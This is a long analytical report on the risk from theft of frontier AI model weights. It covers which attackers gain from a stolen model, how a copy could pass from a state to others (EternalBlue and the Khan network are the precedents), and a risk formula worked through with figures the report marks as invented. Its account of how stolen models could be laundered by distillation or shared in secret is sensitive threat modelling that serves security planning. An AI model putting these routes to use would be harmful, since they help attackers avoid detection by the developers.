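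Anthropic built its assessment of this risk around moderately well-resourced programmes. It considers such weapons highly unlikely overall, because someone would have to start a programme in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. But it finds each step plausible on its own and thinks the harm could far exceed that of COVID-19. It also finds it hard to imagine AI helping defenders against these weapons more than it helps attackers.

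Tests on the developer's own version of a model may understate the abilities a thief would get. Anthropic removed some of Opus 4.6's training data to make the model less dangerous, which somewhat reduced its abilities in the tests. Anthropic says a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning. A state with its own biological data and AI engineers is better able to do this than almost anyone else, so the safeguard would do least against the class of attacker most likely to steal the weights.

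Anthropic's threshold has also become a poorer test of what states gain. In 2025, a model could cross it by substantially speeding up a state programme. According to the commentator thezvi, the August 2026 Risk Report considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. A model that only made a state's existing experts faster wouldn't cross the narrower threshold.

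For novel weapons, the premise that states gain little from stealing a model depends on the model, and it is less likely to hold as models become more capable. Anyone who judges the risk of theft by states to be low would have to rely mainly on the belief that few states would build or use such a weapon.

### Cyberattacks and other uses by states

State hackers have obvious uses for a model. Google DeepMind says that models able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but it stays at Security level 2+ because it expects automated defences and adaptation by society to limit the damage from a theft. It also thinks that stronger security would slow innovation too much.

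That reply holds better for some targets than for others. A large software company can use AI to find flaws in its own products and release fixes within days. A hospital or water company with old equipment may take years to replace it.

The argument is weaker for criminal hackers. A capable hacking model without safeguards would be very valuable to a ransomware gang, and such gangs are among the more capable non-state thieves. Hacking is therefore the area where attackers are most likely to have both a strong use for a model and some chance of stealing it. Any measure that stops OC3 attackers is worth more against hacking than against biological weapons, where most of those who would gain from a model are far less able to steal it.

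Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security-focused commentary, points out that the Risk Report has no chapter or formal rating for it either. Yet the commentary finds that hacking drove more of the changes in the report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on protecting weights. thezvi understands the omission, since a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but he thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice.

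States could also gain in ordinary military and intelligence work, which has usually needed experienced analysts and highly trained engineers. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a page on the company's own tests, reports that models are making consistent progress on simulated intelligence and weapons development tasks. A state short of analysts and engineers could use a stolen model to do more of this work.

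The result depends on which uses count as misuse. An assessor who counts only attacks that kill very large numbers of people could still find that theft by a state adds little risk. But states want models for spying on dissidents, sabotage and better weapons for a war of aggression, so an assessor who also counts these uses can't accept the premise that states gain little.

### Automated AI research

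A model that can do AI research is most useful to someone with a large amount of computing power, since new ideas have to be tested by training models. A top state could run thousands of copies and use the results to build an even better model, while a lone actor could do little with it. The argument therefore fails for AI research, because the attackers most able to steal the model would also gain the most from it.

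Google DeepMind warns that unrestricted access to a model that fully automates AI research could let an actor with enough computing power reach far more dangerous abilities quickly. It therefore recommends SL4 for such a model, even though this could hamper innovation. Stealing the model could also make the argument fail for other kinds of harm, because the thief might use it to build one that is much better at hacking or designing weapons.

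The company is less worried about models that only speed up research, because it expects the speed-up to come from many models working together with a company's tools and procedures. A thief who took only the weights wouldn't have those tools and procedures. This is a fair reason to think the thief would gain less, though a state with its own AI companies would already have similar tools.

States may also start to benefit before a model reaches these thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's February Risk Report for missing the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for acceleration, but a model reaches it only once it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. By then, the weights would already have been worth stealing for some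 time. The company also sets alert thresholds that warn it when a model is getting close, so it can act earlier.

### Whether AI could help criminals steal like states

Even where the argument holds today, AI could change who is able to steal a model. RAND published its grades in 2024, before AI agents could carry out most of a hacking campaign. An OC3 operation has ten skilled people and an OC4 operation has 100. If agents did the work of the other 90, a criminal gang (OC3) could match the labour of a state's standard operation (OC4).

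AI agents can't give a criminal gang everything that a state has, such as legal protection or access to intercepted communications. They also can't plant a spy in a data centre, although they might help to find an employee who would take a bribe. Of the eight methods of attack that RAND's experts thought infeasible for criminals, those that mainly need skill and labour are likely to become feasible first, while those that need a state's powers may remain infeasible.

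The Russian-speaking group's failure to reach an unreleased Claude model is some evidence that developers' defences still work against criminals. But its campaign lasted four days and targeted about 30 companies. An OC3 group can spend several months on one operation, so the failure is weak evidence of what a patient group could do to a single company.

Developers can also use AI to defend themselves. They have their newest models before any outside attacker does, so they can look for weaknesses in their own systems first. But they have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one weakness. Zhang cites early polling of experts which suggests that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. If so, a developer could become more vulnerable to criminals without making any mistakes.

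A small improvement in criminals' chances can matter because there are many criminal groups. Suppose that 20 groups each have a 0.5% chance of stealing a model in a given year. If their chances are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If AI raises each group's chance to 2%, the total rises to about 33%. (The rates are invented, and one good defence could stop all of the groups at once.)

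The gain from a stolen model can also grow after the theft. Engineers keep getting better results from existing weights, by training them further or connecting the model to better tools. Anthropic allowed for this in 2025 by requiring a check on whether new testing was needed once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. A developer that finds a model more dangerous than it thought can protect its own copy better, but a thief may already have another copy.

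For most kinds of misuse, the argument's premises need to hold only until open models catch up with the stolen one. But by then developers will have built more capable models, and they can't assume the premises hold for those.

### Putting limited security effort where it prevents most harm

Defenders of the exclusion can accept most of these objections and still reasonably reply that no developer can protect against everyone, so it should begin with the protection that prevents the most harm for its cost. Anthropic argued in 2025 for putting the strictest safeguards on the models that pose the greatest risk, and the same reasoning can apply to choosing which attackers to defend against.

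Suppose, using invented figures, a developer can afford one of two security projects this year. The first would cut the chance of a criminal or terrorist group getting the model from 10% to 2%, and the second would cut a top state's chance from 80% to 70%. A theft by the group would do 50 units of expected harm, and a theft by the state 10. The first project would then prevent 4 units of expected harm and the second only 1, so the developer should choose the first, even though the state is much more likely to get the model.

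Once it has done so, the remaining expected harm is 1 unit from the group and 8 from the state. The reply therefore justifies the order in which the developer improves its security, but it doesn't show that theft by states adds little risk. A developer that can't yet stop a state should still include the expected harm from the state in its estimate.

The benefit of stopping a state also depends on what other developers do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three developers have equally capable models and that a state has an independent 50% chance of stealing each one. The state would then have about an 88% chance of getting at least one. If one developer cuts its own figure to 10%, the state's overall chance falls only to about 78%. Google DeepMind similarly says that its recommendations will work only if the entire field adopts them. It also allows itself a lower level of security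 if that level matches what others apply to similar models.

That exception is reasonable for one company but risky if every company adopts it. Each could cite the others' weak security as a reason not to improve its own, and the state would keep its 88% chance. A common standard would avoid this, which is why both companies address their most demanding recommendations to the whole industry.

The reply is least convincing for automated AI research, where a top state may be the thief who would do the most harm. Protection against such a state would come near the top of the list, but it also takes the longest to build. Thiergart's group hopes to give American developers the option of SL5 by 2028. If a developer starts this work only once its model can automate AI research, the model could be exposed to top states for years.

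## How a stolen model could pass from a state to other attackers

The argument that theft by states adds little risk assumes that a state keeps the model to itself. But a stolen model can pass from the class of attacker that took it to another class through sale, gift, publication or a second theft, which is called an onward leak. The model's exposure to one class therefore depends partly on its exposure to others. Even if a developer can keep out every criminal gang, a gang could still get the model after a state steals a copy and loses control of it.

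### Anthropic's two theft scenarios

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists ways someone could get lasting help from its models with a known chemical or biological weapon, two of which involve theft. In one, the attacker steals the weights for his own use. In the other, someone else steals them and makes a version without safeguards "relatively widely available", and the attacker uses that version.

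Anthropic thinks the second scenario is unlikely for two reasons. Weights are hard to steal, and the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down. (Anthropic removed part of this passage from the public version for safety reasons.)

The first reason gives little reassurance if a top state is the first to steal the model, because Anthropic's claim that theft would be difficult doesn't cover state-backed attackers. The only reason left is Anthropic's claim that it would notice the theft.

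The developer would probably notice a public service running the stolen model. Banerjee suggests that the developer train the model to react to a secret phrase, then confirm a suspicion by typing that phrase into the service. The developer could then ask the hosting company to take the service down. It could do less about files that people had already downloaded. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked through a file-sharing network in March 2023, Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating.

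Private sharing is much harder to notice. A state can give a copy to an ally's intelligence service without announcing it, and Anthropic can't type a secret phrase into a system it can't reach. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with jailbreaks, which it pays companies to search for on the dark web. By February, the companies had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces. Anthropic admitted this could mean either that there were none or that the companies hadn't got into the right places.

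Anthropic can also miss misuse of models that it hosts itself. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned about the data-labelling contractors' API key only from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks. A stolen copy on a foreign government's servers would send Anthropic no traffic to monitor.

A CIA employee copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and the agency found out only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. An internal CIA review concluded that the agency might never have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them.

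Anthropic's two scenarios don't cover a thief who shares the model with only a few others. The closest item on its list is a secret jailbreak sold on the black market. Anthropic thinks such a jailbreak is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, because all the seller's customers would have to keep quiet and the would-be attacker would have to be one of them. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, and it is fairly convincing for an amateur with no connections but weaker for an armed group that already works with the state.

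### Deliberate supply to allies and proxies

A state could give a model to an ally in return for money, technology or political support. It could also give one to an armed group that fights its enemies, as Iran has given Hezbollah rockets and drones.

Supplying a model for hacking or choosing military targets would fit this pattern. Helping a group make a contagious pathogen would be far riskier for the state, which could suffer both the disease and the retaliation. Instead of handing over the weights, the state could run the model on its own servers and let the group send questions, as a developer does with its customers. The group would gain the model's abilities, but the state could monitor the group's use and cut off its access.

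Banerjee thinks other countries might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model's weights. He doubts the weights would be worth that much if open models were only a couple of months behind, and he expects only countries competing in AI to be interested. $100 million would be useful to North Korea, though it is only about a fifteenth of what the FBI says the country stole from Bybit.

### Corrupt staff, contractors and second thefts

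An employee of a state service could sell a stolen model for far less, because he didn't pay for the operation to steal it. In October 2025, Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. Over about three years, he had taken at least eight components that his employer had meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies.

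Contractors who hack for a government may also hack for themselves. In March 2017, US prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, with directing hackers who had broken into Yahoo. They alleged that one of the hackers also searched Yahoo accounts for credit card and gift card numbers. A contractor who used a stolen model for a government's espionage could likewise use it for their own ransomware attacks.

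A model that a state holds closely may still reach many people. Anthropic argued in its July 2026 position on open-weight models that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. Anthropic meant a model that China trained itself, but a stolen one could go to the same two organisations. Both are very large and rely on outside companies, so the number of people able to misuse or sell the model would depend on how strictly each limited access.

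Every organisation that receives a copy of the stolen model also becomes a target. A criminal gang that can't get through the developer's defences might get through those of a state contractor that holds a copy. In February 2024, someone publicly posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for police and intelligence agencies. The leak shows that such a contractor can fail to protect its own files.

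An attacker who wants to steal the model from the state that first stole it has to know where the copy is. Rival intelligence services are the most likely to find out, because they already watch that state. Another state may therefore be more likely than a criminal gang to steal the model this way.

### Publishing a model derived from the stolen one

A state could let one of its AI companies train a new model on the stolen model's answers, and the company could then publish the new model's weights. This kind of training, called distillation, would avoid the usual obstacles because the company wouldn't need customer accounts, the developer couldn't ban it, and the company could get the stolen model's full reasoning as often as it liked.

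According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If someone publishes such a model, its dangerous abilities spread beyond any single government's control. Anthropic was writing about companies that collect answers from its hosted models, but the point applies at least as strongly to a company that has the original model's weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, publish the weights of their own models.

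This route could reach more people than any of the others. The new model could be small enough to run on cheap machines, removing one of the main barriers for lone actors. The developer would also have trouble proving the new model's origin, because a secret phrase trained into the original might not work on a model trained only on the original's answers. However, the new model would usually be weaker than the stolen one, and the state would lose some of its advantage over everyone who downloaded the new model.

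### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The best-known case of a state losing control of a digital weapon involves EternalBlue, a program that exploits a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software to run code on another computer over a network. Most accounts say that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it, though Grossman (2017), who reverse-engineered it at the security company Check Point, wrote only that the NSA had "allegedly" done so. The agency reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

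In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers offered to auction tools that it said came from the NSA. The group couldn't sell them at the price it wanted, according to the Norwegian security company mnemonic (2017), and later gave them away. On 8 April 2017 it published the password to one of the encrypted files it had released the year before, and on 14 April it published the EternalBlue exploit. Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (*EternalBlue*, 2018) describe the 14 April leak as the most damaging of the group's five.

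Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many users hadn't installed it. Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before WannaCry. Some of the early attackers were criminals who installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines.

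WannaCry began on 12 May, 28 days after EternalBlue's publication. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin, and used EternalBlue to spread to other computers by itself. It infected more than 300,000 machines and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Some estimates put the losses as high as $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

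NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered Ukrainian companies through a tampered update to their accounting software, then spread through their networks using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their files by paying. It soon reached companies far beyond Ukraine, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

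This is strong evidence that several classes of attacker can use a leaked tool within weeks. It is weaker evidence that a leak lets amateurs cause a disaster, because states were probably behind both of the worst attacks. Without EternalBlue, North Korea and Russia might have found another way to spread their programs, but it would have taken them more work.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so the case doesn't show whether a corrupt employee or a second theft is the greater danger. If the auction was genuine, the case is an example of a failed private sale ending in publication.

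Some of the NSA's tools may have spread before the April 2017 leak. A Chinese hacking group reportedly used them from March 2016, though the public learned of this only in 2019. The group may have captured the tools when the NSA used them in an attack.

### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied stolen technology on purpose. In the early 1970s, he worked for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. A colleague, Frits Veerman, noticed that Khan was asking for more and more secret information and warned the company, which didn't act. Khan took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and in 1976 the government founded the laboratory where he developed them. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

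Khan's network, which included a Swiss engineer and a Malaysian parts manufacturer, sold centrifuge technology to Iran from about 1987, and later to North Korea and Libya. In October 2003, the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, after the network had operated for more than 15 years.

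People still disagree about whether the Pakistani state was the supplier. The government said Khan had acted without permission, while Khan later claimed officials had known. An outsider assessing Pakistan in 1990 could have been right that its leaders wanted to keep the technology to themselves but wrong about where it would end up.

All of the network's known customers were states, so the case is weak evidence about whether a government would supply terrorists. It does suggest that some buyers gain less than they hope. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said it was still at a very early stage. Libya needed working factories as well as designs, whereas a buyer of model weights needs only computers and a few engineers to start using them.

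### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Model weights are much larger than an exploit. WannaCry was a 3.64-megabyte file, so a one-terabyte model would be about 275,000 times as large. Size makes it harder to copy a model out of a well-guarded network unnoticed, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who can carry out a hard drive. When the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken secret files home for years, it seized about 50 terabytes of data, although not all of it was classified. Once a one-terabyte model is outside the network, downloading it takes about 22 hours over a 100-megabit home connection.

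The cost of hardware is a more lasting barrier. WannaCry ran on its victims' own computers, but a frontier model needs expensive machines for as long as anyone uses it. A leak would therefore help another state or a rich criminal group much more than a lone actor.

An attacker who uses an exploit has to send it to the target, where a skilled defender can capture and reuse it. If a state uses a stolen model to write an attack, the defender may capture the attack but not the model's weights. In this respect, a model should leak less easily than EternalBlue did.

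A state that steals a model is unlikely to publish it deliberately. Publication would help its rivals, and Banerjee expects discovery of the theft to damage the state's diplomatic relations. Developers would also tighten their security, which could prevent the state from stealing the next model. But the model could still leak, as EternalBlue did even though the NSA had strong reasons to keep it secret. A state's interest in secrecy has much less effect on an employee who needs money and could sell the model.

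A leaked model loses value as open models catch up. Anthropic found that open models typically performed between its Sonnet and Mythos models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that open models could have detected several of the flaws Anthropic highlighted when it announced Mythos, according to research by the security company AISLE. However, AISLE gave the models the relevant code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. EternalBlue, by contrast, lost value as people updated or replaced vulnerable computers.

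Finally, defenders might get less warning of a leaked model than of a leaked exploit. The NSA was able to tell Microsoft which flaw to fix before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. A state that lost a stolen model would have to admit the theft to warn anyone, and no single update could protect people from everything the model can do.

### What an assessor would have to estimate

An assessor would first need to estimate the chance that a holder leaks the model in a given year. The precedents give little help. If the NSA had EternalBlue for five years before losing it, the rate is one leak in five years, or roughly 20% a year. But EternalBlue is famous because it leaked, and intelligence services have probably kept many other tools secret for much longer, so 20% is likely too high for a typical tool. On the other hand, private transfers rarely become public, so a count of known leaks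 would be too low.

Official reporting won't fill this gap. Anthropic's compliance framework treats unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but Anthropic can report only the thefts it discovers, and it may never learn where the copies went.

The chance of a leak also depends on how many services hold the model. Suppose, for illustration, that one state service has a 5% chance of leaking it each year, or about 10% over two years. If it shares the model with four other services that are equally careful, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it within two years is about 40%. An assessor should also give separate rates for leaks to other states, to criminals and to the public, because most routes lead to only some of these groups.

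The other quantity is the time until open models catch up, after which a leak no longer matters. The earlier the leak, the longer the recipients have an advantage. Let h be the yearly chance of a leak and T the number of years until open models catch up. If h is small and constant, the chance of a leak within that time is about hT, and a leak gives the recipients an advantage for T/2 years on average. Their expected advantage therefore lasts about hT²/2 years. If h is 5%, that is about 5 days if open models catch up in nine months and 21 days if they take eighteen. Because doubling T quadruples the result, an error in T matters more than the same percentage error in h.

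An estimate of T should be specific to the ability that matters and the copy that leaks. If the state has trained the model further on secret weapons data, open models may take much longer to match it, although the state would probably guard that copy more closely. If the state can keep stealing newer versions, open models may never catch up with the copy it holds.

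## Combining the classes into one estimate of misuse risk

A developer deciding how well to protect a model has to weigh states, criminals and lone actors together. It can estimate how much misuse the model would add for each class of attacker, then sum the estimates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users and not extrapolating from a single test or group.

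### The formula

For one kind of attack, the risk that a model adds each year is:

Added risk = Σ E × N × a × (s₁ − s₀) × H

The Σ means that the assessor works out the product for each class and adds the products together.

- E is exposure, the chance that a typical member of the class has the model without safeguards.
- N is the number of actors in the class.
- a is the attempt rate, the average number of attempts each actor makes in a year.
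- s₁ − s₀ is uplift, the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model minus the chance that it succeeds without it.
- H is the harm done by a successful attack.

E is the expected fraction of the class that has the model, not the chance that at least one member has it. If 20 out of 1,000 lone actors have the model, E is 0.02. E is also 0.02 if there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 have it and a 98% chance that none do. The average risk is the same in both cases.

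An "attempt" has to mean the same thing in the attempt rate and in the success rates. If it means a month's work on a weapon, attempts will be fairly common and nearly all will fail, whereas attempts defined as releasing a finished weapon will be much rarer and will succeed more often. Combining an attempt rate based on the first definition with success rates based on the second would greatly overstate the risk.

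The formula assumes that having the model doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. This is a simplification, because people are more likely to try if they expect to succeed. An assessor can drop the assumption by replacing a × (s₁ − s₀) with a₁s₁ − a₀s₀, where a₁ and a₀ are the attempt rates with and without the model.

### An attack with a known pathogen

The table applies the formula to attempts to kill many people with a known pathogen. All the figures are invented. H is 1 for every successful attack, so the results are in extra successful attacks per year.

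| Class | E | N | a | s₀ | s₁ | Added risk if everyone has the model | Added risk given each class's exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top states | 0.8 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
| Organised criminals | 0.1 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 |
| Lone actors | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.0009 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.0451 | 0.00098 |

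The 1,000 lone actors together make five attempts a year. If they all had the model, each attempt would be 0.9 percentage points more likely to succeed, which would add 0.045 successful attacks a year, or about one every 22 years. Their exposure is 0.02, so they add 0.0009 successful attacks a year.

The total added risk, given each class's exposure, is about 2% of what it would be after a full release. An assessor who called the model "exposed" because states could steal it, and then assumed that everyone had it, would overstate the added risk by a factor of about 46.

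Lone actors account for 91% of the 0.00098 total, even though they are the class least likely to have the model. Halving their exposure would cut the total by almost half, while preventing states from stealing the model would cut it by only 8%.

### An attack on infrastructure

The next table uses the same exposures and numbers of actors but covers cyberattacks that disable infrastructure such as a power grid. States attempt these far more often than biological attacks, and the model gives states more help with them.

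| Class | a | s₀ | s₁ | Added risk if everyone has the model | Added risk given each class's exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top states | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| Organised criminals | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Lone actors | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | 0.003 | 0.00006 |
| Total | | | | 0.053 | 0.033 |

For infrastructure, the total added risk given each class's exposure is 62% of the total for a full release. States account for 97% of this remaining risk. Keeping the model from criminals and lone actors therefore prevents most of the added risk from known pathogens, but only 38% of the added risk to infrastructure.

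The two totals shouldn't be added, because H is 1 in both tables and the attacks may do very different amounts of harm. If a successful pathogen attack did 1,000 times as much harm as a successful attack on infrastructure, the pathogen risk would be about 30 times the infrastructure risk, even though the pathogen attack is much less likely.

### Which inputs change the answer most

Doubling any input except a success rate doubles that class's contribution. An input therefore matters most if it could be wrong by a large factor and belongs to the class that contributes most to the total. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the pathogen example.

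| Change | Total | Compared with 0.00098 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States certainly have the model | 0.0010 | 1.02 times |
| A state's successful attack does ten times as much harm as anyone else's | 0.0017 | 1.7 times |
| Having the model doubles lone actors' attempt rate | 0.0020 | 2.0 times |
| A state's copy has a 5% chance of reaching everyone | 0.0027 | 2.8 times |
| One of the four states is in a desperate war and its attempt rate is 0.05 | 0.0030 | 3.0 times |
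| Lone actors' exposure is 0.2 | 0.0091 | 9.2 times |

The leak matters because it gives the model to the class that contributes most to the total. States have the model with a probability of 0.8, so there is a 4% chance that they have it and it then reaches everyone. Weighting the full-release figure of 0.0451 by 4% and the original 0.00098 by 96% gives an average of about 0.0027. With the leak included, making the model impossible for states to steal would cut the total by about two-thirds instead of 8%.

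This calculation treats the four states as sharing a single copy. If each state had an independent 80% chance of having its own copy, and each copy had a 5% chance of leaking to everyone, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15%. The total would then be about 0.0076, nearly eight times the original figure. In the infrastructure example, a single 5% chance of a leak raises the total by only about 2%, because the states that add most of the risk already have the model.

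In the pathogen example, each state makes one attempt in 2,000 years on average. If war removed the restraints on one state and its attempt rate rose to one in 20 years, states would account for about 70% of the total. If this happened to all four states, the total would be about nine times the original.

Most of the danger would come from the war itself. A state that attempts 0.05 attacks a year, each with a 50% chance of success, would average 0.025 successful attacks a year without the model, and the stolen model would add only 0.002.

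War could also affect other classes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflict short of war between great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. The paper attributes this mainly to the transfer of AI capabilities to more groups and to AI's help with planning attacks. In the formula, the transfer would raise exposure and the help with planning would raise uplift.

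The formula leaves out accidents. Suppose one of the four states has a biological weapons programme, and the stolen model would raise its yearly chance of an accidental release from 1% to 2%. With an exposure of 0.8, that adds an expected 0.008 accidents a year, eight times the total for deliberate attacks. An accident might do much less harm than a planned attack, but accidents should have their own row in the table.

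### Marginal and absolute risk

The answer also depends on what "without the model" means. Anthropic assesses both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

To estimate marginal risk, an assessor sets s₀ to the attacker's chance of success with the best other model it could get, including one stolen from another developer. To estimate absolute risk, the assessor sets s₀ to the chance of success without any such model, and E to the chance that the attacker gets at least one.

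Suppose three developers have equally capable models and states have an independent 80% chance of getting each one. The chance that a state gets at least one is 99.2%. If any one developer had no model, it would still be 96%, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points. In the infrastructure example, each developer could correctly report a marginal risk from states of about 0.0013. But the three models together add about 0.040, which is about ten times the sum of the three marginal figures. A regulator who added up the reported figures would miss about 90% of the risk.

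Small increases in risk can also add up over time. If five releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous release, together they raise it by about 61%.

A company deciding on one release needs to know the marginal risk, because it controls only its own models, while a government setting rules for every developer needs to know the absolute risk. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report considers both but summarises each danger in a single verbal rating, such as "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons. The summary doesn't break that rating down by class of attacker.

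*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct test of marginal risk before the release of the model Beam. Twenty people had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. With so few participants and one large outlier, the comparison was inconclusive. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. This is a claim about absolute uplift, which a comparison of two models can't establish because it doesn't show how well people would have done without either model.

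### GovAI's estimate for lone actors

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) makes a similar calculation for lone actors. He considers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. He leaves out states and groups the size of Aum Shinrikyo, which he says need separate analysis.

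Righetti multiplies six quantities:

1. The number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. The share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. The share of those who would overcome practical obstacles, such as the screening of DNA orders
4. The share who would try in a given year
5. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. The number of deaths in an epidemic

He based his estimates on past attacks, comparisons with other crimes, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). He then asked how the risk would change if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helped them write a satisfactory attack plan.

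| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
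| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

(Righetti's summary tables label the fourth row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he uses the figures as success rates.)

In his central estimate, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 50,000 a year. The ranges are very wide, with a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000 for the 14,000 estimate.

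Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 8,000 with it. Righetti's figures may have influenced theirs, so this agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

Multiplying Righetti's central values group by group gives nearly the same totals. Even among lone actors, AI changes which group contributes the most risk. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, while science and engineering graduates account for about 60% of the risk with AI.

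The attempt rates are probably the weakest input. Estimates were about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year based on past cases, and 0.1 based on a comparison with plots to kill US presidents. Survey answers for graduates ranged from under 0.01 to 100. Righetti also doubled the rates for everyone except biology PhDs in the AI scenario, reasoning that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Without that doubling, his central values would give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The doubling, which the simpler formula leaves out, therefore accounts for nearly half of the increase.

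He also estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. At that rate, about 8% of those willing to spend a month would spend a year. Lone actors who first had to obtain stolen weights and get them running would use up some of their patience before starting on the weapon.

Righetti estimates the risk before any safeguards, so he doesn't reduce it for the chance that attackers can't get the model. In his central estimate, AI adds 12,000 deaths a year. If the attackers' exposure were 0.02, the invented figure from the pathogen example, that number would fall to about 240. With the 5% leak from a state, it would rise to about 710.

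### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers all five of RAND's grades of attacker. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs (OC1) to espionage by top states (OC5) and including ransomware attacks by criminals (OC3) and sabotage of infrastructure (OC4). Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

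A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains why the project went beyond testing what AI can do. Dangerous abilities are only the source of a risk, and tests of them often leave out the attacker's behaviour, the target and the path to harm.

The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers without significant help from AI. They divided an attack into the steps it needs, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplied the chances of completing each one. Small gains at each step can therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 60% to 70%, the overall chance of success rises from about 8% to 17%.

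The researchers then asked how each quantity would change if AI could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts estimated the changes for ransomware attacks on small companies, both before and after a group discussion. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, they ran simulations to combine the estimates and their uncertainty.

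With the best AI available in October 2025, the risk rose in seven of the nine models. The risk from phishing by amateurs rose the most, but AI did not consistently help weaker or stronger attackers more. No single one of the four quantities drove the increase across all the models. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that uplift falls steadily as attackers become more capable.

In the other two models, which cover espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. The apparent reduction is therefore very weak evidence that top states gain nothing from AI.

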